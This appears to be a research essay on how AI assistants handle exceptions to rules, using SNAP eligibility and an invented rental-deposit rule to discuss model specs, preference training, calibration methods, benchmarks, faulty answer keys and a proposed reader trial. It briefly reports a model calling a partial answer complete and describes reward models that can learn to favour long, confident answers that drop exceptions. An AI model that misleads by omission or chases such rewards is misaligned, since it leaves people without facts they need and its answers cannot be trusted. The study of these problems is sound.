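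It is easier to want to hear every risk before seeing the full list. According to Merz, a medical society once told a Louisiana court that a laminectomy, a common back operation, has 156 known risks. Merz thought that listing remote and minor risks would probably make a patient's choice worse. The courts that did most to establish the patient's right to information also refused to make it a right to hear everything. *Montgomery* lets a patient decline to hear about the risks, and *Canterbury* requires doctors to disclose only what is material.

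The objection is reasonable when an assistant makes the full rule hard to get. Hall explains that, under either American standard, the draft requires doctors to answer a patient's relevant questions truthfully. An assistant should do the same. If someone asks for every exception, it should give her all the exceptions it knows, however poorly they score on the test, and a link to the official text. It should also never describe a partial list as complete. GPT-5 did this when it wrote "only your income matters," and a shorter answer could not justify it.

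A short answer has to name the groups it leaves out, in words that people in those groups would recognise, because people who don't know about an exception won't know to ask about it. For example, a student who has never heard of SNAP's student rule won't ask about it, even if the assistant is willing to explain it.

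## Putting the requirement into instructions and training

After deciding which exceptions an answer should state, a developer can write the requirement into a public document about its models' behaviour or into the prompt for a single product. It can also train the model by rewarding some answers over others. These methods can conflict, because training may reward wording that the written instructions discourage.

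### What developers' documents ask for

OpenAI sets out its rules in the Model Spec, which it last revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation, and organises the rules around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. OpenAI also removed most of its detailed style rules, as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports from the changelog, and wants style to follow users' preferences more.

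The version OpenAI (2025) published a year earlier is an example of detailed rules. Some of its wording may no longer apply, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new version similar in philosophy and practice.

| Subject | OpenAI's 2025 rule | What it leaves open for the SNAP question |
|---|---|---|
| Directness | Answer the question instead of listing facts | Whether "yes" is a good direct answer when it is wrong in 11 states |
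| Omission | Don't deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding | Which exceptions are material |
| Uncertainty | Express it whenever doing so would or should influence the user's behaviour | What to do when the model knows the rule but not the asker's state |
| Clarifying questions | Weigh the cost of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of asking, and usually attempt an answer | How likely a wrong assumption is, and whom it harms |
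| Caveats | Avoid excessive hedging and disclaimers | Whether a list of 11 states is excessive |

OpenAI's examples call for a clarifying question in some cases and an assumption in others. If someone asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the assistant should assume Rochester, New York, and say so; asking which Rochester breaks the rule. But if someone asks for the Giants' roster and nothing in the conversation shows which team they mean, guessing breaks the rule. Like the Rochester question, the SNAP question has a likely answer. But a student who meant Rochester, Minnesota, would soon notice that the listed colleges were in New York, while a Texan who reads "your savings won't count" gets no sign that the answer is about other states.

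Two other rules from 2025 could remove exceptions by accident. One was to leave out a detail if the assistant was uncertain about it and it wasn't essential. A model unsure how SNAP treats students might then say nothing about them, even though a student would want to know that a separate rule exists. The other was to give long answers on complicated topics, such as the small claims process, and short answers to simple factual questions. "Can I get SNAP with $10,000?" looks like a simple factual question, so a model might answer it briefly and leave out the exceptions.

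The 2025 rules also differed in what could override them. Those on uncertainty, clarifying questions and hedging were "guidelines", which context alone could override. Only an explicit instruction could override the rule against misleading omissions. If a user asked for a quick answer, the assistant could therefore leave out "I think", but it was still not allowed to mislead her by leaving out an exception. A strict format was harder to reconcile with the rule on omissions. If a developer demanded a single word, the assistant was usually supposed to give the best answer that fitted, even though one word could not tell both a Texan and a Californian what they needed to know.

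Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement. *Claude’s constitution*, by Askell, Carlsmith and other contributors, sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave. Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution* describes the aim as "skill, judgment, nuance, and sensitivity" in real decisions. Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, writes that the constitution's account of honesty includes being calibrated and forthright. An online guide, *Claude’s Constitution*, quotes Anthropic as saying that the risk of too much caution is "just as real to us" as the risk of harm or dishonesty. Claude has to decide how many exceptions to include, since being forthright is a reason to mention Texas and avoiding too much caution is a reason to leave out dozens of rarer provisions.

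Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct is mainly about human control. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026) reports that the draft puts this control ahead of capability, autonomy and completing a task, and that a model should fail a task rather than work around a rule. These priorities don't help a model choose between a short answer and a full one. Microsoft had not yet trained models on the draft, and it intends to use a revised version from 2027.

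A written rule also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 short conversations covering the whole Model Spec. GPT-4o complied in 72% of them, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. They caution that the conversations aren't weighted by importance or by how often such cases come up, so the percentages matter less than the comparison between models.

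### Why "be concise" and "mention all exceptions" fail

The instruction "be concise" limits an answer's length but doesn't specify what to cut. A model can follow it by replacing a condition, such as the names of 11 states, with a shorter hedge like "usually." It can also drop the condition and keep the background on how SNAP works.

The instruction "Mention all exceptions" has no clear stopping point, because many exceptions have their own exceptions and the model has no way to confirm that it has found them all. Under this instruction, the rule on strikers counts as much as the Texas asset limit, regardless of what the asker has already said. Even a complete list of exceptions could have left out the danger in the eight-month trip, which came from a separate rule on citizenship.

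Combining the two as "be concise but include important exceptions" is an improvement, but it leaves the model with the hard part, deciding which exceptions are important. General requests for accuracy can also have the opposite effect, as they did with two of the models Peters and Chin-Yee tested. A better instruction describes something a reader could find in the answer, such as a condition in the first sentence.

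### A sample specification

A developer could put the following wording, which nobody has tested, in a product's prompt or use it to write training examples. It gives steps for applying the earlier requirement that an exception's expected benefit must exceed its burden on readers.

1. **First sentence.** Give the result that best fits what the asker has told you. If a fact you don't know could easily reverse it, put that condition in the same sentence or the next one, in words the asker can check.
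2. **Exceptions to state.** State each remaining exception that is likely enough and costly enough to justify the reading time. Always state one that could lead to deportation, prosecution, eviction or the permanent loss of a right, unless the asker's facts rule it out. Treat a separate rule triggered by the same plan in the same way.
3. **Exceptions to leave out.** Leave out any that the asker's facts exclude. If several small ones remain, name the groups they cover in one sentence.
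4. **Questions.** Answer first, then ask for the fact most likely to change the result. Ask first only if every default answer would be dangerous or useless. Ask about plain facts, not legal categories.
5. **Unsettled law.** Say which point is undecided, what rule applies now, and who or what could settle it.
6. **Your own doubt.** Look the point up if you can. If you are still unsure, attach the doubt to that claim only. Never use "usually" or "may" in place of a condition you could state.
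7. **Requests for brevity.** Cut background and explanation before conditions. If the required format has no room for a condition that could reverse the answer, break the format and say why.

The last rule departs from OpenAI's 2025 approach to strict formats. It would cause trouble for software that accepts only "yes" or "no", so its developer should add a third value, such as "depends", with a field for the missing fact.

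Examples would help a model apply these rules, but they need to be difficult. Mowshowitz criticises many of the new examples in OpenAI's Model Spec because their answers are too obvious to teach a model what to do in hard cases. If every good answer in a set of examples added an exception, the model would learn to add exceptions everywhere. Some examples should therefore show a good answer that leaves out a true exception, and explain why it was left out.

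### A deposit that hasn't come back

This example uses an invented rule about rental deposits. A landlord must return the deposit or send a list of deductions within 30 days after the tenant moves out, but the 30 days don't start until he has her new address in writing. If he misses the deadline, he can't keep any of the deposit. The rule doesn't cover people who rent a room in the landlord's own home. If he sold the building during the tenancy, the new owner owes the money. Courts disagree about whether a landlord who missed the deadline can still sue for damage.

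A tenant writes, "I moved out six weeks ago and haven't heard a word from my landlord. Can he keep my deposit?" Under the sample specification, the assistant could answer:

"No, as long as he has had your new address in writing for more than 30 days. If he hasn't, it's worth sending now, because his 30 days start when he gets it. Different rules apply if you rented a room in his own home. Courts disagree about whether he could still sue you for damage, so it's worth keeping any photos of the place."

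The answer puts the condition about the address in its first sentence because many tenants might not have sent one, and a tenant who sues too early could lose the filing fee. The next sentence explains how to fix the problem if she hasn't sent her address. The answer doesn't explain what a list of deductions must contain, because she has already said that she heard nothing. It also leaves out the sale of the building, which affects few tenants and changes whom she should ask for the money.

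The assistant doesn't need to ask a clarifying question, because she can check for herself whether she sent the address. It states the disagreement between the courts as a fact about the law, so she won't think the assistant is unsure about the deadline.

The instruction "Be concise" could produce the answer "No, he had 30 days to return it," which is wrong for a tenant who never sent the landlord her address. With "Mention all exceptions," the answer would also cover the sale of the building, the contents of a deductions list and whatever else is in the statute. If the tenant had mentioned living in the landlord's spare room, the best answer would instead begin with the rules for lodgers.

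### How training changes the amount of hedging

Developers commonly train assistants on human preferences. Raters see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Developers then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the raters' choices, and adjust the assistant so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model.

A rater comparing two answers about SNAP probably isn't in the asker's position. Unless she looks up the rule, she may find "Your savings won't count against you" clear and helpful, and the version that mentions 11 states fussy. *Relying on the Unreliable* reports that raters in the preference data it examined were biased against text that expressed uncertainty. Training on such choices can remove useful hedges along with useless ones, and may also remove conditions if raters see them as hedging.

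Raters may also prefer long answers because they look thorough. If they do, the reward model can learn to give credit for length itself, and the assistant can raise its score by adding any plausible material. Together, the two preferences would favour long, confident answers that still leave out an exception. Majithia and colleagues found similar answers about British government services, though they didn't study how developers had trained the models.

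User feedback adds to the pressure. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update to GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 reduced unnecessary caveats and reflected user feedback. Another update that month cut back on teasing phrases such as "If you want…". Both changes may have improved most answers. But an Ohioan can complain about a list of states she didn't need, while a Texan who needed the list and never saw it won't know it was missing. Agencies that judge their chatbots by user surveys have the same trouble detecting omissions.

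### A penalty for wrong answers

Many tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a model with only a 10% chance of being right therefore scores higher on average by guessing (0.1) than by admitting that it doesn't know (zero). Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this kind of grading encourages confident errors.

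"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a stated threshold, *t*. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The penalty is one point at a threshold of 50%, three at 75%, and nine at 90%.

Let *r* be the chance that the model's answer is right. Its average score for answering is

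*r* − (1 − *r*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*r* − *t*)/(1 − *t*).

This is positive only when *r* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 75%, answering gains a model 0.2 points on average at 80% confidence and loses it 0.6 at 60%. A model therefore scores best by answering only when its confidence is above the threshold and otherwise responding "I don't know", provided its confidence estimates are accurate.

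The rule works when the model lacks information about a state's limit, such as whether Alaska still has an asset limit. It works badly when the model has every state's limit but hasn't been told where the asker lives. In the earlier example, "yes" is right for 80 of every 100 people who ask about their $10,000 and wrong for the other 20.

| Answer given to 100 askers | Score at *t* = 75% | Score at *t* = 90% |
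|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 80 − 60 = 20 | 80 − 180 = −100 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |
| "Yes, unless you live in one of these 11 states: …" | 100 | 100 |

Raising the threshold makes "I don't know" score higher than an unqualified "yes". Neither is what the asker needs, since the model could tell everyone the right result by adding a condition. That conditional answer scores well only if the grader accepts it as correct, and a grader that compares it with a reference answer of plain "yes" might mark it as hedged or wrong.

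The penalty is also the same for a wrong "yes" and a wrong "no". For SNAP savings, the wrong "no" usually does far more harm, so a developer training a model on benefits questions would need to penalize it more.

### Training wording to match confidence

A threshold determines when a model answers, but not when it should write "probably" rather than "almost certainly". Researchers have tried prompts, further training and rewriting to address this.

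Prompts help some models much more than others. When Tao and colleagues told models to hedge if unsure, Qwen3-235B's AUROC on difficult factual questions rose from 0.51, about chance, to 0.70. The average gap between how confident it sounded and how often it was right fell from 30 percentage points to 19. GPT-OSS-120B's AUROC rose only from 0.47 to 0.56, and its gap narrowed only from 66 points to 63.

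They also fine-tuned (further trained) a much smaller Qwen model, with 8 billion parameters, on examples from their dataset of hedged wording. They report consistent gains on several sets of questions in matching confidence to accuracy and separating right answers from wrong ones. This suggests developers can build the habit into a model instead of relying on each product's prompt. However, results for a small model on factual questions may not carry over to a leading assistant answering questions about benefits.

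Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, leave the original model unchanged and edit its finished answers. Their system works in four steps:

- It estimates how confident the answer will sound to different readers.
- It corrects that figure, using a formula fitted to earlier answers that were right or wrong.
- It looks up hedges that readers would associate with the corrected figure.
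- It has a language model rewrite the answer with those hedges.

If answers that sound 90% sure are right only 60% of the time, for example, the system might change "It is" to "It's probably".

They tested the system on five open models and three sets of questions. It improved the match between confidence and accuracy by up to 58%, and a measure they call faithfulness by up to 66%. Faithfulness improves when readers would be less surprised to learn whether an answer was right, and a confident mistake counts more heavily if readers would agree on how confident the wording sounds. These maximum gains were on the same kinds of questions that the researchers used to fit the correction.

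Better hedges would not fix the SNAP answer, because the Texan could not learn from even a perfectly calibrated "probably" that she is an exception. Rewriting is also risky, since the models that Belem and colleagues tested often changed a sentence's certainty when asked only to paraphrase it. A system that edits finished answers should therefore leave conditions untouched and change only the words that express the model's uncertainty.

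### Teaching the reasons

A model trained on thousands of good answers about SNAP, deposits and visas might learn to state exceptions in those subjects and still leave them out when explaining a parking rule. Training it on the reasons for stating exceptions might carry over better to other subjects. For example, the training documents could explain that a reader covered by an exception usually can't tell when an answer has left it out.

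Kutasov and colleagues (May 2026) provide some indirect support in *Teaching Claude Why*, which compares ways of training older Claude models to behave well. Training a model directly on cases resembling the test improved its results on that test but not on separate audits. Training a model instead to advise people facing ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas almost to zero. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs also helped.

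The study was about ethical behaviour and did not look at exceptions. Choosing which exception to mention also takes factual knowledge, such as how many tenants forget to send a new address, so a model could fully accept the reasons for warning people and still misjudge which warning matters. Developers would probably need to train models on both explanations of why conditions matter and worked examples of how to choose between them. To find out whether the explanations help, they could train one model on examples alone and another on examples with explanations, then compare their answers on rules that neither had seen.

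## Testing whether an answer has the right exceptions

A test comparing those two models would need to penalize both leaving out an exception that matters and adding one that doesn't. Few published tests do both, and some don't let the model state any conditions.

### A test for the deposit rule

To test answers about the invented deposit rule from the previous section, the test's author first writes down the rule with its source and date. The author then lists its exceptions and any separate rules that the same situation could trigger, as the eight-month trip triggered a citizenship rule. People who work with the rule estimate how many askers each exception covers and how much harm a mistake would do. These estimates determine which exceptions an answer should state and which it should leave out.

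The author then writes askers who differ in one fact. In the starting message, the tenant asks whether her landlord can keep the deposit after six weeks of silence. Each of the other versions adds a sentence:

- "I emailed him my new address the day I left." The answer no longer needs the condition about the address.
- "I never gave him my new address." His 30 days haven't started, so he isn't late.
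- "I was renting his spare room." The rule doesn't cover her.
- "The flat was on the third floor." Nothing changes.

The test includes the third-floor version because models can react to details that shouldn't matter. In *CONTEXTADAPT*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2026) tested how 12 models apply professional rules on honesty, autonomy and confidentiality. In some scenarios they changed only the stakes, not what the rule required. On honesty in medicine, Llama 3.1 70B scored 100% when the stakes were high and 8.8% when they were low.

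Suppose that, based on the experts' estimates, an answer to the tenant's starting message earns 4 points for the right default, 5 for the condition about the address, and 2 for mentioning lodgers, and loses 1 for each needless detail. The table leaves out the unsettled question of whether the landlord can still sue.

| Answer | Default | Address | Lodgers | Needless details | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
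| "No, he had 30 days to return it." | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| The sample answer from the previous section | 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 11 |
| Everything in the statute, including the sale of the building and the contents of a deductions list | 4 | 5 | 2 | −2 | 9 |

If the tenant has already emailed her address, the condition about it is unnecessary. The same three texts then score 4, 5 and 3, so the full list does worse than the one-line answer. To score well with both tenants, a model must change its answer to fit each tenant's facts.

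The columns are more useful than the total because answers with opposite faults can have the same total. An answer that gives the default and the address but omits lodgers would total 9, as the full list does. The points are judgements about whose mistakes matter most, so a developer should publish them with the results.

### Pairs of askers

The two people who ask about SNAP in Propel's test, one in Texas and one in California, are already a pair of this kind. The prompt tells the model to answer only YES, NO or REFUSE, so a computer can mark the answers. A model that answers NO to both people gets one of the two wrong.

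But both askers name their state, and a one-word answer can't include a condition. The pair shows whether a model can apply the asset limit when given the asker's state, but not whether it would have mentioned Texas to someone who didn't name a state.

Another pair of multiple-choice questions, from Propel, comes closer to testing whether an answer has the right exceptions. In the first, someone on SNAP has just started a job and asks when to report the income. The correct choice is "It depends". The second adds that she lives in California and that her income reporting threshold is "N/A", so the correct choice is that she can wait until her next report or recertification. A model that always chooses "It depends" gets only the first question right.

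*Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) uses pairs on a larger scale. It covers 50 US government benefits, with two questions about each, one from someone who qualifies and one from someone who doesn't. Every question contains all the facts the model needs, so this test also doesn't show what happens when a fact is missing. *Learning When Not to Decide* (2026) tests that case. It scores models separately on complete benefit claims and on 139 claims that lack a critical fact, and it counts false approvals and false denials among the incomplete ones.

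The score for a refusal depends on the purpose of the test. Propel might tolerate a refusal when comparing general-purpose models if a wrong answer would do serious harm. It would mark refusals down much more when testing its own SNAP assistant, because someone who gets no answer may spend an hour on hold with the state agency.

### When every fact counts the same

Majithia and colleagues' test on British government questions can be used to mark long answers, unlike Propel's one-word format. A language model splits the answer into claims and checks each against the facts in a reference answer. The score, F1@K, combines precision (the share of the answer's claims that the reference supports) with recall (roughly, how much of the reference the answer covers).

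Let *K* be the number of facts in the reference, *n* the number of claims in the model's answer, and *S* the number of those claims that the reference supports. Then:

precision *P* = *S* / *n*

recall *R* = the smaller of *S* / *K* and 1

F1@K = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Suppose a reference answer about SNAP has ten facts. One is that $10,000 is over the limit in Texas, and another is that people can apply online.

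| Model's answer | *S* | *n* | F1@K |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten facts | 10 | 10 | 1.00 |
| All except applying online | 9 | 9 | 0.95 |
| All except the Texas limit | 9 | 9 | 0.95 |
| All except the Texas limit, with one other fact split into two claims | 10 | 10 | 1.00 |
| All ten, plus a true exception missing from the reference | 10 | 11 | 0.95 |

An answer that leaves out the Texas limit loses no more points than one that leaves out the online form. It may lose none, because recall depends on the number of supported claims, regardless of which facts they cover. An answer also loses points for including an exception that the reference omits, even when the exception is true and decisive.

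A better version would check each reference fact separately and weight it. If the Texas limit had a weight of 10 and the other nine facts a weight of 1 each, an answer that omitted only that limit would have a recall of 9/19, and its score would fall from 0.95 to 0.64. An answer that omitted only the online form would score 0.97.

Majithia and colleagues marked answers against the short model-written reference answers rather than the gov.uk pages, because a page often has different conditions for different readers and the judge would have to work out which applied. This makes marking easier, but the only exceptions that count are those the model included in the reference. Three people checked a sample of 100 questions and answers.

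When a model gives a wrong figure, it also helps to know where the figure came from. *GT-FENG* (2026) compares wrong answers about Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes, with other official figures for the same state. A match could mean, for example, that the model gave the limit for parents to someone who asked about infants. It also shuffles the answers between states to estimate how many matches would occur by chance. The same method could show whether a wrong SNAP limit is an old one or another state's.

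### Conditions and follow-up questions

ShARC, a 2018 test, covers follow-up questions. It has 948 passages of rules from government websites, each with a user's question and a tree of yes-or-no follow-ups. At each step, the model must answer yes or no, mark the passage as irrelevant, or ask for a missing fact.

*Few-shot Policy (de)composition in Conversational Question Answering* (Erwin, Axelrod and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for this test that works out when to ask a question. A language model turns the rule into yes-or-no conditions joined by "and", "or" and "not". Each condition is true, false or "maybe", which ranks between the other two. "And" takes the lowest value among its conditions and "or" takes the highest. If the whole rule comes out as "maybe", the system asks a follow-up question.

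Suppose the tenant gets her deposit back if the landlord has had her address for more than 30 days and she wasn't his lodger. If she wasn't a lodger but hasn't mentioned the address, the first condition is "maybe" and the second is true, so the result is "maybe" and the missing fact matters. If she was a lodger, the result is false regardless of the address, and asking about it would waste her time. A test's author could use this logic to work out which facts matter for each asker.

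The best ShARC score that Erwin and colleagues list is 77.9%, by a system trained on the test's own examples. Their system, which used Llama 3 70B and 20 worked examples, scored 70.2%. Both results predate the leading models of 2026.

Erwin and colleagues examined 160 of their system's 470 errors on ShARC's development questions and judged 36% of those 160 answers arguably correct. For example, one rule exempts items sold to charity from tax, and the system sometimes responded, "Are you selling the item to an eligible charity?" This response never matched the answer key, often because the key's answer relied on an unsupported assumption that the buyer was a charity. A model trained to do well on such a key would learn not to ask.

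ShARC also has no place for "yes, unless", but ConditionalQA (2021) does, because it asks a model to read a policy document and give every answer that could apply, with its conditions. In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) ran three current models on ConditionalQA's 285 development questions. Haiku 5.5 scored 58.6%, GPT6 Luna 47.9% and Gemma 4 31B 47.2%. These scores measure the answers but not whether the attached conditions were right. They also count 24 questions for Luna and 53 for Gemma as zero because the output was missing or in the wrong format. The official scorer skips such questions, which would have raised Luna to 52.3% and Gemma to 58.0%.

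ConditionalQA's answer key has faults. One question asks who can accompany Lucy to a grievance meeting at work, "other than a colleague and her trade union representative", if her employer's HR policy allows it. The key still lists the colleague and the representative. It also attaches the condition about HR policy to one of the other answers, although the question already assumes that the policy allows it. A model that correctly left out those two people and the condition would lose marks.

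*When and What to Ask* (2026) introduces AskBench, a test that runs over several turns of conversation. An AI judge has a list of the missing facts and counts one as resolved only when the user has supplied or confirmed it. The judge also labels each of the assistant's messages as either a clarifying question or a final answer. A message such as "Probably yes, since most states ignore savings. Which state do you live in?" is both, so a test that rewards answering before asking would need a third label.

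OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), which uses doctors' criteria to score answers in medical conversations, distinguishes between uncertainty that more information from the user could reduce and uncertainty that it could not. A SNAP test should do the same. If a user asks whether USDA will finish its new rule, a model should get no credit for asking which state the user lives in, because knowing the state would not help answer the question.

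### Missed exceptions and wrongly applied ones

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi come closest to counting both kinds of error. For some professional rules, they wrote scenarios where an exception clearly applies, scenarios where it clearly doesn't, and borderline cases. For example, a solicitor may sometimes act without a client's current instructions. In one scenario, the client is unconscious in hospital and a filing is due today, so the exception applies. In another, the client has missed two calls and nothing is urgent, so it doesn't.

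The 12 models failed to apply a valid exception in 3.5% of the relevant responses and applied one wrongly in 1.3%. These figures come from only 24 exception scenarios, which no practising professional checked. The models had all the relevant facts and were instructed not to hand the decision back. The test therefore measured how well they apply exceptions, and a model could do well on it but still not warn a user about an exception she hadn't mentioned.

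A test that counts only one kind of error can favor a change that makes answers worse. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 68 scenarios under an invented law on spacecraft, with many rules of the form "required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". The model wrongly denied seven. When prompted to check each exemption independently, it wrongly denied only four, but it wrongly approved 20 cases it had previously got right, and its accuracy fell from 90% to 65%. A test that counted only wrong denials would have scored the new prompt as an improvement.

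Simpson and colleagues' company sells a rival system for applying rules, so their comparisons between the two call for caution, though this comparison between two prompts calls for less. They also found that GPT-5.4's score on insurance rules rose from 96.6% to 100% between March and April 2026, with the same model name and prompt. Developers therefore need to date each result and repeat the test even when the model's name hasn't changed.

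Exceptions also make it harder to find every rule that applies. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can list every rule in a content-safety policy that a conversation breaks. The best model, GPT-5.5, got the whole list right 54.0% of the time when the rules were independent, and 35.3% when some rules created exceptions or extra conditions for others. A list with any mistake gets no credit, so the score doesn't show whether the mistakes were serious.

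### Who marks the answers

Even a well-designed test can mark answers incorrectly. One tax test that Xiao and Cai audited deleted decimal points before comparing amounts, so $259,487.13 became 25,948,713. Fixing that and an error in how the test handled zeros raised three models' scores from 8 or 9 out of 96 to between 87 and 91, with no change to their answers. In another test, an agent had to tell managers the cost of some equipment and whether their budgets would cover it. Replies that gave the right cost got full marks even when they were wrong about the budget.

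A check for particular words could miss errors in exceptions, since an answer could mention Texas and still give the wrong limit for it. Answer keys also go out of date. One of Propel's early checks looked for "$292", which was then the maximum monthly SNAP benefit for one person. The maximum is now $306, so the old key would mark a correct answer wrong.

Some questions have no single right answer to put in an answer key. Propel's *Beyond Average* describes an invented SNAP applicant in North Carolina, Maria, who shares a flat with her former partner Jordan until their lease ends. They say they shop and cook separately, but they share a fridge, and Jordan has covered part of the rent three or four times. If he counts as part of her household, his wages put her over the income limit. Propel had a language model read the file in three roles. As a legal aid lawyer, it assigned 80% to Jordan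 being outside the household. It assigned 50% to checking further as an eligibility worker, and 46% to checking further as a SNAP director.

These were three AI personas, although Propel consulted people who had run benefits decisions before writing them. The case shows how one file can support several readings, but not how often real experts would disagree. The answer key for a case like Maria's should credit an answer that identifies Jordan's status as unresolved, not a confident yes or no.

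Human markers disagree about how well simplified legal texts keep their meaning. In *JUDGEBERT* (Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues, 2025), five law students rated how well GPT-4 Turbo's simplifications of 297 French insurance texts kept their legal meaning, including details and exceptions. The students' agreement was only 0.10, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Two of them were much stricter than the others. Agreement was higher, at 0.55, when they sorted the texts into types such as definitions and exclusions.

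The markers may have disagreed partly because they had to give a single overall mark from 1 to 10 without seeing the rest of the contract. They should find it easier to agree on a narrower question, such as "Could a Texan tell from this answer that she is over the limit?"

Automatic measures of similarity are a poor substitute for human ratings. BERTScore, a common one, rated the simplifications higher than the students did in 82% of cases. Removing "unless you live in Texas" from a long answer leaves nearly all the words unchanged, so the score may barely change. Beauchemin and colleagues trained their own measure on the students' ratings, and it matched them much better, but an average of five people who disagree is an unreliable standard.

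AI judges are cheaper, but their agreement can look better than it is. Two of the judges in Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi's main test agreed on 90.8% of responses. Because most responses were good, the two judges would have agreed on about 83% by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here it is (0.908 − 0.832) / (1 − 0.832), or about 0.45. Pairs of judges disagreed on between 5% and 9% of responses, more than the 3.5% rate of missed exceptions. The study reduced this problem by taking the middle of three verdicts, but small differences between models on exceptions could still come from the judges.

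*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study by researchers at Meta, tested whether nine AI judges would stand by their verdicts. One task was to decide whether answers to political questions hedged. On average, the judges changed a yes-or-no verdict 12% of the time after a mild expression of doubt, and 54% of the time when told that independent reviewers disagreed. Nobody challenges the judge in an ordinary marking run, so the rate for trivial changes, such as adding random text to the prompt, is a fairer guide. Across all tasks, trivial changes altered 2% to 9% of verdicts, depending on the model. Among the signs that were easy to obtain, initial disagreement among the judges best predicted that a verdict would change, so a developer could use several judges and send split decisions to a person.

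### The missing reader trial

None of these methods shows what a reader does with an answer. Propel says the ultimate test of whether an answer is user-friendly has to come from users.

A trial with the SNAP question could make the comparison that earlier studies lack, between a named exception, a hedge and a disclaimer. Participants would imagine that they have just lost their job, have no income and have $10,000 in savings, but they would answer for the state they really live in. Some would live in the 11 states where $10,000 is over the limit, and the rest elsewhere. Within each group, a computer would randomly assign one of four answers:

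- "Your savings won't count against you when you apply for SNAP."
- The same sentence with "usually".
- The same sentence followed by "AI can make mistakes, so check important information."
- The same sentence with the 11 states named as exceptions.

Readers should be randomly assigned to answers within each group, because people in Texas may differ from people in California in many ways besides their asset limit. The test then compares Texans who read different answers. Readers should also be free to stop reading early, as they would be with a real answer.

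The trial would measure four outcomes:

- **Understanding.** Would $10,000 put you over your state's limit? Everyone gets this question, including people whose answer left the exception out.
- **Choice.** Would you apply, not apply, or check first?
- **Confidence.** How sure are you, from 0 to 100? A good answer makes people surer when they are right than when they are wrong.
- **Seeking help.** Does the reader open the state agency's page or ask a follow-up question? This helps a Texan who read the plain default, but an Ohioan with a correct answer doesn't need it.

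### How many readers it needs

To compare the share of people who make a mistake after two different answers, the usual estimate of the number of readers needed for each answer is

*n* = 7.85 × [*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)] / (*a* − *b*)²

where *a* and *b* are the two shares. The 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none.

Suppose half the readers in the 11 states wrongly think they qualify after reading the plain default, and naming the states cuts this to 40%. Then *n* is 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.01, or about 385 readers per answer. Testing four answers takes 1,540 readers, all of them covered by the exception. Comparing each of the other three answers with the default also makes a false positive more likely, and a standard correction for that raises 385 to about 513 readers per answer.

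If the researchers recruit from the general public instead, most participants will be people the exception doesn't cover.

| Share of people the exception covers | Readers needed if recruited at random | Readers needed if all are covered |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7,700 | 1,540 |
| 1% | 154,000 | 1,540 |
| 0.1% | 1,540,000 | 1,540 |

If an exception applies to 1% of readers, an ordinary trial with 1,000 readers per answer would include about ten people it covers. Even if the answer misled all ten, the overall error rate would rise by only one percentage point. Researchers therefore have to recruit these people deliberately, for example through legal aid offices or by screening a large panel. For exceptions that depend on something sensitive, such as immigration status, they could invent a rule and randomly assign each participant the facts of an imagined case.

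The trial needs far more readers outside the exception than inside it, because the harm to those outside is probably rare. In the earlier example, naming the states stopped being worthwhile if it led more than ten of 800 eligible people, or 1.25%, to give up. If 5% give up after the plain default, detecting a rise to 6.25% takes about 5,330 readers per answer. With only 385 per answer, the trial could reliably detect a rise only if it reached a little over 10%. A developer could therefore learn very little from a small trial that finds "no significant deterrence".

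The researchers should report results separately for people inside the exception and eligible people outside it, then weight the two groups to match the people who really ask. Suppose naming the states cuts mistakes inside the exception from 50% to 40% but raises the share of eligible people who give up from 5% to 6%. In a trial with equal groups, errors fall from 27.5 to 23 per 100 readers. If the exception covers 20% of the people who really ask, errors among them fall only from 14 to 12.8 per 100. Using the dollar values from the earlier example, the change would save $120 by preventing two wasted applications but lose $800 from 0.8 of a benefit claim, so the answer with fewer mistakes would be worse overall.

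People may also choose differently in an imagined situation than in a real one, so the best answers from the panel could go on to a trial in a working assistant, with users' consent. Researchers would follow up to see who applied and whether the state approved them. They would ask those who didn't apply enough about their circumstances to tell whether they were right not to. Everyone in either trial should get the full, correct answer at the end, including the Texans who read that their savings wouldn't count.
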